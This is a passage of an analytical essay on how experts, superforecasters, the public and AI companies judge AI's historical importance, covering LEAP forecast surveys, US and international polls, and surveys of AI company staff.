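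The mean levels cover only people who answered both times, so newcomers to the panel can't explain the rise. If each level is ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' increase of 0.20 means they expected about 1.6 times as much impact as before, and the superforecasters' increase of 0.39 means about 2.5 times as much. The superforecasters most often picked level 7 as the most likely outcome in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. Among the experts who answered twice, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

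Individual forecasts changed a great deal, which these averages don't show. Over nine months, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. On a scale where each level is ten times the one below, about a quarter of participants changed their forecast by more than a factor of ten. Some presumably had good reasons, while others may have forgotten their first answer.

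The average rise still looks too large to be due to chance. If the individual changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9. With roughly 200 experts answering twice, chance would typically shift the average by about 0.06, a third of the actual rise.

The experts' answers about AGI in the same survey suggest that many of them don't think AI has to match people at all mental work to reach level 9. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20% chance by 2039, well below the 35% that the experts gave to level 9 or 10 by the end of 2040. The comparison is rough because it sets medians against averages. But Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 among language researchers, many of whom took a new industrial revolution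 seriously without caring much about AGI.

Mowshowitz would find the ratings above level 8 odd for a different reason. LEAP's experts gave level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10, but he found it hard even to imagine AI stopping at 9. Soon after Silver's book came out, he thought existing AI already guaranteed an 8 once people had learned to use it, and that any substantial advance beyond that would lead through the 9s to AI smarter than people, and so to a 10. The deadline may explain part of the difference, since someone could expect AI to reach 9 by 2040 and 10 some years later.

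LEAP's two later surveys covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies. The next survey, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about possible benefits. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by 10% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. The typical expert therefore thought that even rapid progress would probably not produce the explosive growth that Karnofsky's models allow. An invention can change history without raising output that fast, as nuclear weapons did, but this forecast counts against any high ratings that panelists gave because they expected an economic upheaval.

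### Why the mean level is 8 and the expected impact is above 9

The experts' mean rating of about 8 suggests a technology like electricity. Averaging the same answers by size of impact, instead of by level number, puts AI well above that.

Call the impact of a level 8 technology 1. If each step is tenfold, level 9 counts as 10 and level 10 as 100. The experts' probabilities for 2026 then contribute the following:

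- Level 8: 35% × 1 = 0.35
- Level 9: 24% × 10 = 2.4
- Level 10: 11% × 100 = 11

Levels 5 to 7 have the remaining 30% of the probability and add at most 0.03. The total is about 13.8, so the expected impact is nearly fourteen times that of electricity, or level 9.1 on the scale. About 80% of the expected impact comes from the 11% chance of level 10, and hardly any comes from level 8, which the experts thought most likely.

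Both summaries are correct, but they suit different purposes. The mean level, like the most common answer, describes the future the panel thinks is typical. A school deciding what to teach, or a company planning for its most likely market, would reasonably start there. The expected impact is more useful to someone whose losses or gains grow with the size of the event. An insurer in an earthquake zone, for example, cares less about the typical tremor than about a rare one that destroys the city. Silver reasons the same way when he puts nuclear weapons at level 9, mainly because of the destruction they could cause.

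The expected impact is by far the less stable of the two, because it depends on how far apart the levels are. On a real earthquake scale, one step means ten times the shaking but about 32 times the energy. The table shows the expected impact for three step sizes, with the experts' probabilities unchanged.

| Each level is | Expected impact | Share from level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the last | Level 8.7 | About 46% |
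| 10 times the last | Level 9.1 | About 80% |
| 32 times the last | Level 9.4 | About 93% |

The expected impact also depends heavily on the 11% average probability that the panel gave level 10. That average could come from a few experts who are nearly sure of level 10, or from a whole panel giving it about 10% each. Surveys also measure small probabilities worst, as the experiment on estimates of extinction risk showed. A panelist faced with six boxes may put a few per cent in the last one just to avoid writing zero. If the true figure were 5% and the other 6% belonged at level 9, the expected impact would drop from 13.8 times that of electricity to 8.4 times.

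Neither summary covers whether the impact would be good or bad. Silver thought a level 10 outcome was about equally likely to be very good or very bad, and Mowshowitz thinks the odds are worse. LEAP's question also used the phrase "net impact", which some panelists could have read as benefits minus harms. Those panelists might give a middling score to an AI that cured most diseases but also started wars.

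### A misreported question

The same summer survey included a question on the speed of AI progress, and the organisers misreported the results for a time. Panelists read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, and a single AI agent can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave the rapid world a 23% chance.

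Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project on an online forum, pointed out that the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each description, in 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each description was to come true. The two can differ widely. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of plainly rapid progress, and expects 90% of panelists to choose that description if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 34%, but the most likely share is 10%. She might enter any of these three� numbers as her answer, and at least one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question.

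The organisers corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description. They also accepted a second criticism, that the word "best" forces even someone who expects less progress than the slow description to choose one of the three. They asked people to predict a vote so that they could check the result in 2030 and reward those who predicted it. But even after the correction, it is unclear which question each panelist had in mind. This was one of the few questions on which the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts, with 26% against 23%, and that result now means little.

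The Richter ratings don't have this fault, because panelists directly gave the probability that AI would fall in each level, and their answers had to add up to 100%. But the accuracy of these ratings can't be checked, since no vote or statistic will establish in 2040 which level AI reached.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Other LEAP forecasts can be checked, and one has already been tested. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. In the summer of 2025, when only one had been solved, LEAP's panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. The six unsolved problems included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

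| By the end of | A quarter of experts said at most | Median | A quarter said at least | A tenth said at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, arrived in November 2026, thirteen months before the earliest of the three forecast dates. The panel's median forecast for the earliest date was 10%, so quoting only the 60% for 2040 would make the panel look more far-sighted than it was.

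A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Lower scores are better. If the proof counts under LEAP's rules by the end of 2027, the median forecast for that date will score 0.81, worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%. An expert who said 45% will score 0.30. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers as the experts, so their scores would be similar.

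The panelists' low forecasts are partly defensible, because some panelists doubted that the formal requirements would be met in time, not that AI could do the mathematics. LEAP settles the question only when the Clay institute reports a solution and, if people and AI worked together, a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's part was important and probably indispensable. The institute also waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Many panelists with low forecasts cited that delay and thought it made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. They misjudged the rule, since the question required a report that someone had found a solution, not an award.

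Others doubted that AI could do the mathematics. Several wrote that the language models of 2025 never could, and that researchers would first have to invent an entirely new kind of AI. A mathematician on the panel thought the models could apply known techniques but produced nothing a top researcher would find difficult. That may have been true in 2025, but it was a poor guide to the next sixteen months. Many of the optimists relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a prize problem, later identified as one about fluid flow. One expert singled out the Riemann hypothesis as well suited to exploration with AI.

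A single surprise proves little, because one in ten events given a 10% chance ought to happen, but most of the panel's other misses on AI's abilities were also underestimates. At the end of 2025, results on standard tests of AI were already ahead of most panelists' near-term forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months left in the year.

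Earlier forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2022 the institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for a forecasting tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate. Murphy and colleagues add that both seriously underestimated AI progress. But one LEAP panelist slightly overestimated it, expecting scores on a set of very hard mathematics problems to keep rising by about five percentage points every couple of months.

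If forecasters keep underestimating what AI can do, that is only limited evidence that their Richter ratings are too low, because the ratings measure AI's effects on society. Panelists who gave low ratings because of bottlenecks could accept the proof and keep their ratings, since a theorem about prime numbers doesn't increase the energy supply or shorten the time it takes to reorganise a hospital. One panelist had predicted that AI would be slow to solve the prize problems because there was so little money in them. The proof is stronger evidence against low ratings based on the belief that AI can only recombine what it has read.

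The panel gave its latest Richter ratings half a year before the proof. The organisers plan to keep repeating old questions, and the same panelists' next answers could show how many of them think a machine's success in mathematics is any evidence of its place in history.

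## How the public ranks AI among technologies, 2024 to 2026

Members of the public who answered LEAP's question had a list of definitions and time to think. On average, they put AI slightly above the level of social media. Most Americans encounter the question only in ordinary polls, as one item among dozens. Depending on the poll, they seem to think AI has mattered far less than the smartphone or that it will soon overtake the internet.

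### Three polls

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), YouGov asked 1,073 adult US citizens which of three technologies "has been the most revolutionary", defined as having "most fundamentally changed how people live, work, and interact with the world". The internet got 57%, the smartphone 27% and AI 9%. The poll ran from 14 to 18 March 2024, less than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

AI did much better when Gallup asked about the future in June 2025. Majorities expected it to have more impact on society than robotics (66%), the smartphone (59%), the computer (57%) and the internet (56%). A slim majority (52%) expected it to have more impact than the telephone did when it was introduced.

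Two months later the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people to rate AI on a scale where each answer had a familiar technology as an example. The median respondent put AI level with the smartphone, and 7% put it above every other technology.

In surveys, AI ranked a distant third in 2024, first in June 2025 and tied in August. Much of the difference arises because the questions varied, though some opinions probably also changed over those seventeen months.

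### Past and future

YouGov asked what AI had already done, while Gallup asked what it would do. YouGov's poll suggests that many people would have answered the two questions differently. In the same poll, 14% said AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it very or somewhat likely to become so. Together these groups made up 58% of the sample, but only 9% of the sample called AI the most revolutionary of the three technologies, so at least 49% held one of these views about AI's intelligence but didn't rank it first.

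The 9% figure also reasonably reflected AI's effects up to March 2024. At that point, 37% of respondents said they never used AI tools, and another 20% weren't sure whether they did. Only 22% used them at least once a week, whereas the internet had been part of most people's lives for two decades.

### One winner or several

YouGov's respondents could pick only one technology, while Gallup's compared AI with one technology at a time. AI could therefore win every comparison in Gallup's poll and still do worse in a three-way vote.

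Gallup's percentages limit how much worse AI could have done in a three-way vote about the future. If 56% ranked AI above the internet and 59% ranked it above the smartphone, the two groups add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people, and at most 56%, ranked it above both. AI would therefore have received between 15% and 56% of the vote.

The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range. For it to be as low as 15%, about 41% of Americans would have to think AI will beat the internet but not the smartphone. That is unlikely, because twice as many YouGov respondents chose the internet as chose the smartphone. So the three-way format explains only part of the gap between 9% and 56%. The rest must come from asking about the future instead of the past, the fifteen months between the polls, or differences between the samples. YouGov uses volunteers and Gallup uses a panel it recruits at random,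 but the errors Pew measured in opt-in samples averaged about six points, far too small to explain the rest of the gap.

By the same arithmetic, Gallup's five results are compatible with anything from 0% to 52% of people putting AI above all five technologies, so they don't conflict with Searchlight's 7%. Searchlight's question was a harder test for AI if people were thinking of electricity or the wheel as well as Gallup's five technologies.

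Gallup's figures for AI against the smartphone and AI against the internet differ by only three points. This is also odd, because the internet beat the smartphone by 30 points in YouGov's poll, so AI should do much worse against the internet. Perhaps opinion on AI is so divided that few people place it between the two. Or perhaps many respondents answered from a general sense of whether AI will be big, whatever Gallup compared it with. If so, the 56% reflects expectations of AI more than how people rank it against the internet.

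### Level with the smartphone

One conflict is harder to resolve. If 59% of Americans think AI will have more impact than the smartphone, then the median American does, but Searchlight's median respondent rated the two equally only two months later.

Ties may partly explain the difference between the polls. A scale lets people rate AI and the smartphone equally, while a head-to-head question pushes them to choose. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 35% of people think AI will matter more than the smartphone, 40% think it will matter about as much and 25% think it will matter less. On a scale, the median answer is "level with the smartphone". If the same people have to choose, and those who lean slightly towards AI make up 24 of the 40 percentage points in the middle, 59% will choose AI. This would reconcile the polls only if many of Gallup's 59% were leaning towards AI rather than convinced.

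The examples on a scale also affect the answers, as they probably did in LEAP's version of the Technological Richter Scale. People differ over how much the smartphone changed. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 34% of those aged 30 to 44 called it the most revolutionary of the three technologies, compared with 21% of those aged 45 to 64. Someone who ranked the smartphone first would be rating AI highly by calling it "level with the smartphone", but someone who regards the smartphone as a smaller computer might give the same answer and mean that AI is only mildly interesting.

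A pollster could measure how much these differences matter by splitting one sample in half at random and giving each half a different version of the question. Without such a test, the disagreement over the smartphone remains unexplained.

### What people pictured

The three polls also reached people with different ideas of what AI is. When YouGov asked in 2024 what first came to mind about AI, the most common answer was robots (21%), followed by chatbots (19%), and 13% weren't sure. People who think of AI as robots would have had trouble answering Gallup's question about whether AI will matter more than robotics.

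Two years later, Pew Research Center (2026) found that people most often associated AI with chatbots, and about one in ten thought of robots or science fiction. Pew used different wording, so the fall in that share may be smaller than it looks, but people did have more experience with AI by then. In a poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov found that 37% used AI tools at least weekly, up from 22% in 2024. The share who never used them fell from 37% to 26%.

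More experience with AI could have raised its rank between 2024 and 2025, but the question's wording also changed, and these polls can't separate the two effects. Repeating the 2024 question would help. The closest thing to a repeat in 2026 is LEAP's survey, in which the public's mean rating of AI barely changed.

In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult U.S. citizens how today's technological progress compares with progress over the past century (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026). Forty-two percent said technology was advancing faster than ever before, and another 30% said faster than average. Only 4% said it was slower. Few Americans, then, share deBoer's view that progress has slowed since about 1970.

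People aged 65 and over were the most likely to say "faster than ever", at 51%, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 44. The older group remembers more of that century, which makes its answer somewhat more credible. But the question was about technology in general, and being the first generation to struggle with new devices may feel much like living through unusually fast progress.

### Large effects without much better machines

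YouGov's spring 2026 poll asked how much AI would affect society and people's own lives, without comparing it with other technologies. Sixty-one percent thought AI would affect society "a lot", 27% "some" and 5% a little or not at all. Only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot.

These answers don't have to conflict, because over half the sample had no job, including 21% who were retired, and a retired person can expect AI to transform offices without expecting much change at home. Yet the gap also appears among people with jobs. In the whole sample, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 41% of employed people thought it would do so in their own industry. People know their own industry better than the national economy, so their answers about the country probably depend more on what they have read and heard.

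People's expectations of how AI will affect their own lives are similar to their reports of how it already has. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports that 58% of 1,741 voters surveyed in February said AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years ago, including 23% who called their lives "very different". In YouGov's poll, 58% expected AI to have at least some effect on their own lives. The match is partly luck, because the wording and the samples differed, but it fits the idea that people judge AI's future effect on themselves by its effect so far.

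It is less clear why so many members of the public expect AI to have large effects on society. LEAP respondents who rated AI highly mostly argued that it would become able to do more and more kinds of mental work. The public doesn't seem to expect that, at least within ten years. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now, and how it will compare in ten years. The table shows the shares who said AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better.

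| Task | Better than professionals now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |

Opinion changes much on only two of these tasks, medicine and driving. A decade of progress adds two points on research, the ability that matters most to Karnofsky's argument.

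Fatigue probably explains some of the similarity between the present and future ratings. Each person rated fifteen tasks twice, first for the present and then for the future, and anyone in a hurry could repeat their first answers. But if the answers are sincere, many Americans expect AI to stay much like today's and still change society greatly as companies and governments use it more widely. Their prediction that AI will affect society a lot would then be more modest than it sounds.

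### Important but unwelcome

In the same YouGov poll, 61% of adults expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 31% thought its effects would be positive. So at least 30% of adults, about half of those who expected large effects, did not think the effects would be positive.

In Gallup's 2025 poll, 64% of Americans planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, and 56% thought AI would have more impact than the internet. At least 20% must therefore have held both views.

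How far disapproval of AI outweighs approval depends on the answers a pollster offers. For Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February about AI's impact on society over the next twenty years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports whether people think AI does more harm or more good.

| Poll in 2026 | Positive, or more good | Negative, or more harm | Middle answer |
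|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31% | 46% | 17%, "neither positive nor negative" |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 16% | 40% | 31%, "equally positive and negative" |
| Gallup | 9% | 39% | 52%, equal amounts of harm and good |

The negative share hardly varies, but the positive share in YouGov's poll is more than three times Gallup's. It seems many people who lean towards AI will choose a middle answer if it sounds right to them, but most opponents won't. The middle answers also differ in what they imply about AI's importance. Someone who expects enormous effects of both kinds could choose "equal amounts of harm and good", while "neither positive nor negative" also suits someone who expects hardly any effect.

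Public expectations of AI vary widely by area. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,330 adults from a randomly recruited panel. In the survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, compared with 24% for the effectiveness of government, 22% for the creative arts, 19% for the economy, 14% for household utility costs and 5% for relations between the United States and China. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also to make them poorer has to weigh one against the other when asked about its overall effect.

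People can disapprove of a technology's effects and still think it important. In YouGov's technology poll of early 2026, 26% thought social media had had a positive effect on society and 53% a negative one, but few people would take that to mean it changed little. AI's figures were similar, at 29% and 43%, while 77% thought computers had had a positive effect.

Whether Americans are turning against AI depends on the starting year. In Gallup's series, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. YouGov's question about AI's future effects on society shows almost no change in the gap between positive and negative answers. Between March 2024 and spring 2026, the positive share rose from 27% to 31% and the negative share from 42% to 46%, as fewer people said they weren't sure.

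Older technologies lost some approval between 2024 and 2026. In YouGov's polls, the share of respondents who saw the internet's effects on society as positive fell from 72% to 65%, and the share for smartphones fell from 67% to 61%. The share for AI rose slightly, from 26% to 29%. YouGov changed the wording a little between the two polls, which may account for some of these changes. But part of the discontent with AI in polls may be discontent with technology in general.

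### Users and non-users

In the best-known comparison of users and non-users, Gallup found that 71% of users and 35% of non-users saw AI as "just the latest" advance. The question measures whether people see AI as threatening and new, not how much they expect it to matter, so a daily user could choose that answer and still think AI will matter more than the internet. At least 5% of Americans held both views, since 49% chose "just the latest" and 56% put AI above the internet, which adds up to 105%.

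Gallup also found a gap between users and non-users of older kinds of AI, of 27 points for voice assistants such as Alexa and about 20 points for film or product recommendations and for smart devices such as robot vacuum cleaners. Gallup concluded that acceptance may follow as more people use AI.

According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, though a change in the question's wording may have contributed. Over the same period, Gallup found an increase in the share of people who say AI does more harm than good.

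Young adults are the clearest exception to Gallup's expectation. In 2025, 43% of people aged 18 to 29 used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 19% of the oldest group. Yet in 2026, 47% of young adults thought AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues similarly found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next twenty years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

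People who use AI a lot tend to like it more than people who don't, but the age group that uses it most likes it least, and the country's overall opinion of AI has not improved as use has spread. This can happen if enthusiasts adopt a technology first and everyone else follows because their school or employer expects it. Worry about jobs may also contribute. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

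The groups differ less on how large AI's impact is. Gallup found that views of AI's impact on society varied little by sex or age. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 13% of adults under 30 called AI the most revolutionary technology, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over, but that gap could be chance because only 155 respondents were under 30. The age gap is more reliable for the internet, which 66% of the oldest group chose, compared with 46% of the youngest, most of whom don't remember life without it as the oldest do.

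### Other countries

Large international polls have mostly asked how much AI is changing particular parts of life. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Survey*, which Google commissioned, asked about 21,000 adults in 21 countries how much impact AI was currently having on areas including "the way we work". Respondents answered online in September and October 2025, and could call the impact major or minor, and positive or negative. Adding the two "major" answers shows how many people thought the impact was major, whether they saw it as positive or negative.

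| Country | Major positive | Major negative | Major in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 3% | 73% |
| Mexico | 45% | 4% | 49% |
| India | 37% | 6% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 25% | 9% | 34% |
| Canada | 16% | 15% | 31% |
| South Korea | 27% | 2% | 29% |
| Germany | 16% | 11% | 27% |
| United States | 16% | 10% | 26% |
| Japan | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| All 21 countries | 29% | 7% | 36% |

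Canadians and South Koreans were about equally likely to see major effects, but nearly half of the Canadians who saw them thought they were bad, while hardly any of the South Koreans did. In Japan, 32% of respondents saw no impact on work, compared with 8% in the United States, though 18% of Americans didn't know.

The gap between Nigeria and the United States is partly due to how Ipsos recruited respondents. It surveyed Americans through a randomly recruited panel, and people elsewhere through volunteer panels and by recruiting website visitors. In the Nigerian sample, 84% had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 40% in the American one. Nigerians as a whole are unlikely to use AI at twice the rate of Americans, so the Nigerian respondents were probably younger, richer and more often online than most Nigerians.

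People in some countries may also choose the strongest answer more readily. In India, 22% called it extremely likely that AI would create abundance for people to live off by 2050, and 19% called it extremely likely that AI would destroy humanity, both more than twice the average. Indians may expect larger effects from AI, good or bad, or they may be more willing to choose "extremely" as an answer.

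Countries agree more about how widely AI will spread than about what benefits it will bring. Eighty-one percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would be embedded in people's everyday lives and decisions by 2050, the same as the average for all 21 countries. Only 39% of Americans thought AI-created abundance at least somewhat likely, compared with 60% on average. The low approval of AI in American polls therefore doesn't come from doubt that it will become widespread.

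### How Claude's users speak of history

In December 2025, Anthropic's AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Some compared AI with the past, though they weren't given a list of technologies to compare it with.

An unemployed American recalled how cars had replaced horses on city streets and added, "Now people are afraid that they're the horses." This answer would be hard to place in Gallup's poll. The speaker treats AI as one more invention in a line that includes the car, which fits "just the latest", but compares people to the horses rather than to the drivers, who learned to use the car to improve their lives.

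Others thought AI had no precedent. "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself," said a South Korean software engineer. The Israeli lawyer who worried about losing the ability to read contracts without help said thinking "was the last frontier". The lawyer was drawing on experience of checking contracts, but the remark comes close to I. J. Good's idea of the last invention, which rests on a theory of machines that design machines.

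Such remarks show how people connect AI with history, but not how many do, because Anthropic did not count historical comparisons. It used Claude to pick out representative quotations, which its staff then reviewed. The volunteers were also far from typical, since Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of American adults use Claude, compared with 44% who use ChatGPT.

The volunteers mostly wanted help with their own lives. When the interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, 19% wanted help to do their jobs better, and 11% wanted more time for family, friends and leisure. Only 9% wanted AI to solve problems such as disease or poverty. The words "for you" invited personal answers, so the other 91% may still have expected AI to change society. But the answers suggest that many people think of their own lives when a pollster asks whether AI matters. One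 office worker in Colombia, for example, valued AI because it had left them time to cook with their mother the previous Tuesday.

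## What AI companies claim and what sceptics answer, 2018 to 2026

When Claude's users talked about AI, they mostly talked about their own lives. AI company leaders prefer to compare AI with the largest events in history, and they started well before chatbots became useful.

In January 2018 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and "more profound than electricity or fire". *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, collects this remark and several like it. At the time AI could sort photographs and beat the best human players at the board game Go, but it couldn't write a coherent page, so Pichai must have been thinking mostly of AI still to come.

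Bill Gates made a smaller claim, based on AI he had already seen. In 2022 he challenged OpenAI to train a system that could pass an advanced school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months. In March 2023 he wrote that AI was as fundamental as the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. The internet is an 8 on Silver's scale, one point below fire. Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by the time he wrote this.

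In the same month, Anthropic published its core views on AI safety, which said that AI's impact "might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions" and could start to arrive within a decade. The company admitted that almost everyone who had said such a thing about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". This is the same point as MacAskill's low prior. Anthropic still thought the evidence was strong enough to justify preparing for such a change, which requires much less evidence than predicting one.

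Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started", a claim about the AI of that year. He also predicted that the 2030s would probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". People who quote this prediction usually leave out the sentence before it, where he says the 2030s may not be so different in the most important ways, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

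Two months later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. He was talking about AGI, which he thought was probably five to ten years away.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares AI to a stage of life more than to any invention. In January 2026 he wrote that humanity was entering its technological adolescence, an idea he took from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived theirs. The danger he described would come from AI much more powerful than the models available then, but he thought such AI might be only a year or two away.

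By autumn 2026 such comparisons had appeared in a stock market filing. *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale presented AI as a deeper economic change than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. The filing also warned investors that advanced AI might bring catastrophic or even existential risks. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe than Amodei's essays are.

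Apart from Gates's claim and Altman's "takeoff", all these statements are mainly about AI that did not exist when the speaker made them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is unusually clear about the difference between present and possible future AI. It reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also says AI that could design its own successor "would be a major development in the history of technology", but that this has not happened and is not inevitable. A sceptic who points out that today's AI hasn't matched the steam engine is therefore answering a claim that few company heads have made.

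### What Anthropic's staff expect

Company heads speak for effect, so their employees' survey answers may better reflect what people inside the industry believe. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, describes how the two samples differed. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees, from every department, between 9 and 12 August and did not weight their answers. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel between 11 and 23 August. It weighted their answers to match the population, and asked half about 2027 and half about 2030.

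Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those people out of the percentages. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know", so the real difference in confidence is probably larger than the published one.

Both groups gave similar answers about what AI could do in August 2026, but they disagreed about the next four years. American workers on average expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while the staff's average was 75%. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work, compared with 5% of American workers.

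Public expectations also shifted. Morning Consult put the same questions to another 7,613 adults in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. That is a larger rise than chance would normally produce, but a month is too short to call it a trend.

### Information, selection and money

The staff may know more than the public, even though the two groups agree about present AI. The questions about present abilities covered only whether AI could do a task at all, so they may not have revealed a difference in knowledge. The earlier figures on tasks done in a quarter of the time suggest that the groups were much further apart on how much time AI saves. According to Park, beliefs about time savings contributed more than any other answer to the difference between the two groups' economic outlooks.

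Daily experience at Anthropic could easily produce such beliefs. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the company's non-technical employees used AI for coding twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. Someone who has seen that much change in nine months will probably expect far more in the next four years.

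Anthropic favours this explanation. Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experiences of what AI can do, and Anthropic's *Economics* page lists an article titled "Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future". But experience can also mislead. Anthropic's employees write software, which AI does unusually well, and many of them built the tools they use, so a nurse or a builder would be unwise to expect the same changes on the same schedule.

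Some of the staff also have information that outsiders can't check. Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, study how far AI had sped up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. But METR says that much of this private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Employees in some departments probably hadn't seen it.

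The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 supports the view of people working on AI. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few discoveries in any science would rank higher. Less than three months earlier, most members of the public with an opinion had said that AI would not be capable of such a discovery by 2030. People working on AI may still have been right about this one question for reasons that don't apply to the economy.

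Self-selection must account for part of the gap, since people who expect little of AI have little reason to apply to Anthropic. Employees may also grow more convinced after they join. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account in which Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post says these established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company.

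Anthropic has used self-selection to explain other people's opinions. In its survey of about 52,000 Americans, published in June, Anthropic (2026) found that 6% used AI every day both at work and at home. These users worried less than the general public about every harm listed. Nearly two-thirds said they take up new technology early, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic concluded that their lower concern probably reflected the outlook of early adopters. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's own staff. The company could measure the effect by asking recruits these questions on their first day and again a year later.

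The financial interest is very large. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. According to Huxiu's figures, Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in 2025, lost more than $8 billion on its operations, and has promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing and other infrastructure over the coming years. A company can keep such promises only if AI becomes enormously valuable, and it can borrow the money only if investors believe AI will.

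Financial interest explains why a company would repeat these claims in public better than it explains why its employees believe them. Some of the staff's answers would not help promote the company. Those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about as strong among the staff as among the public.

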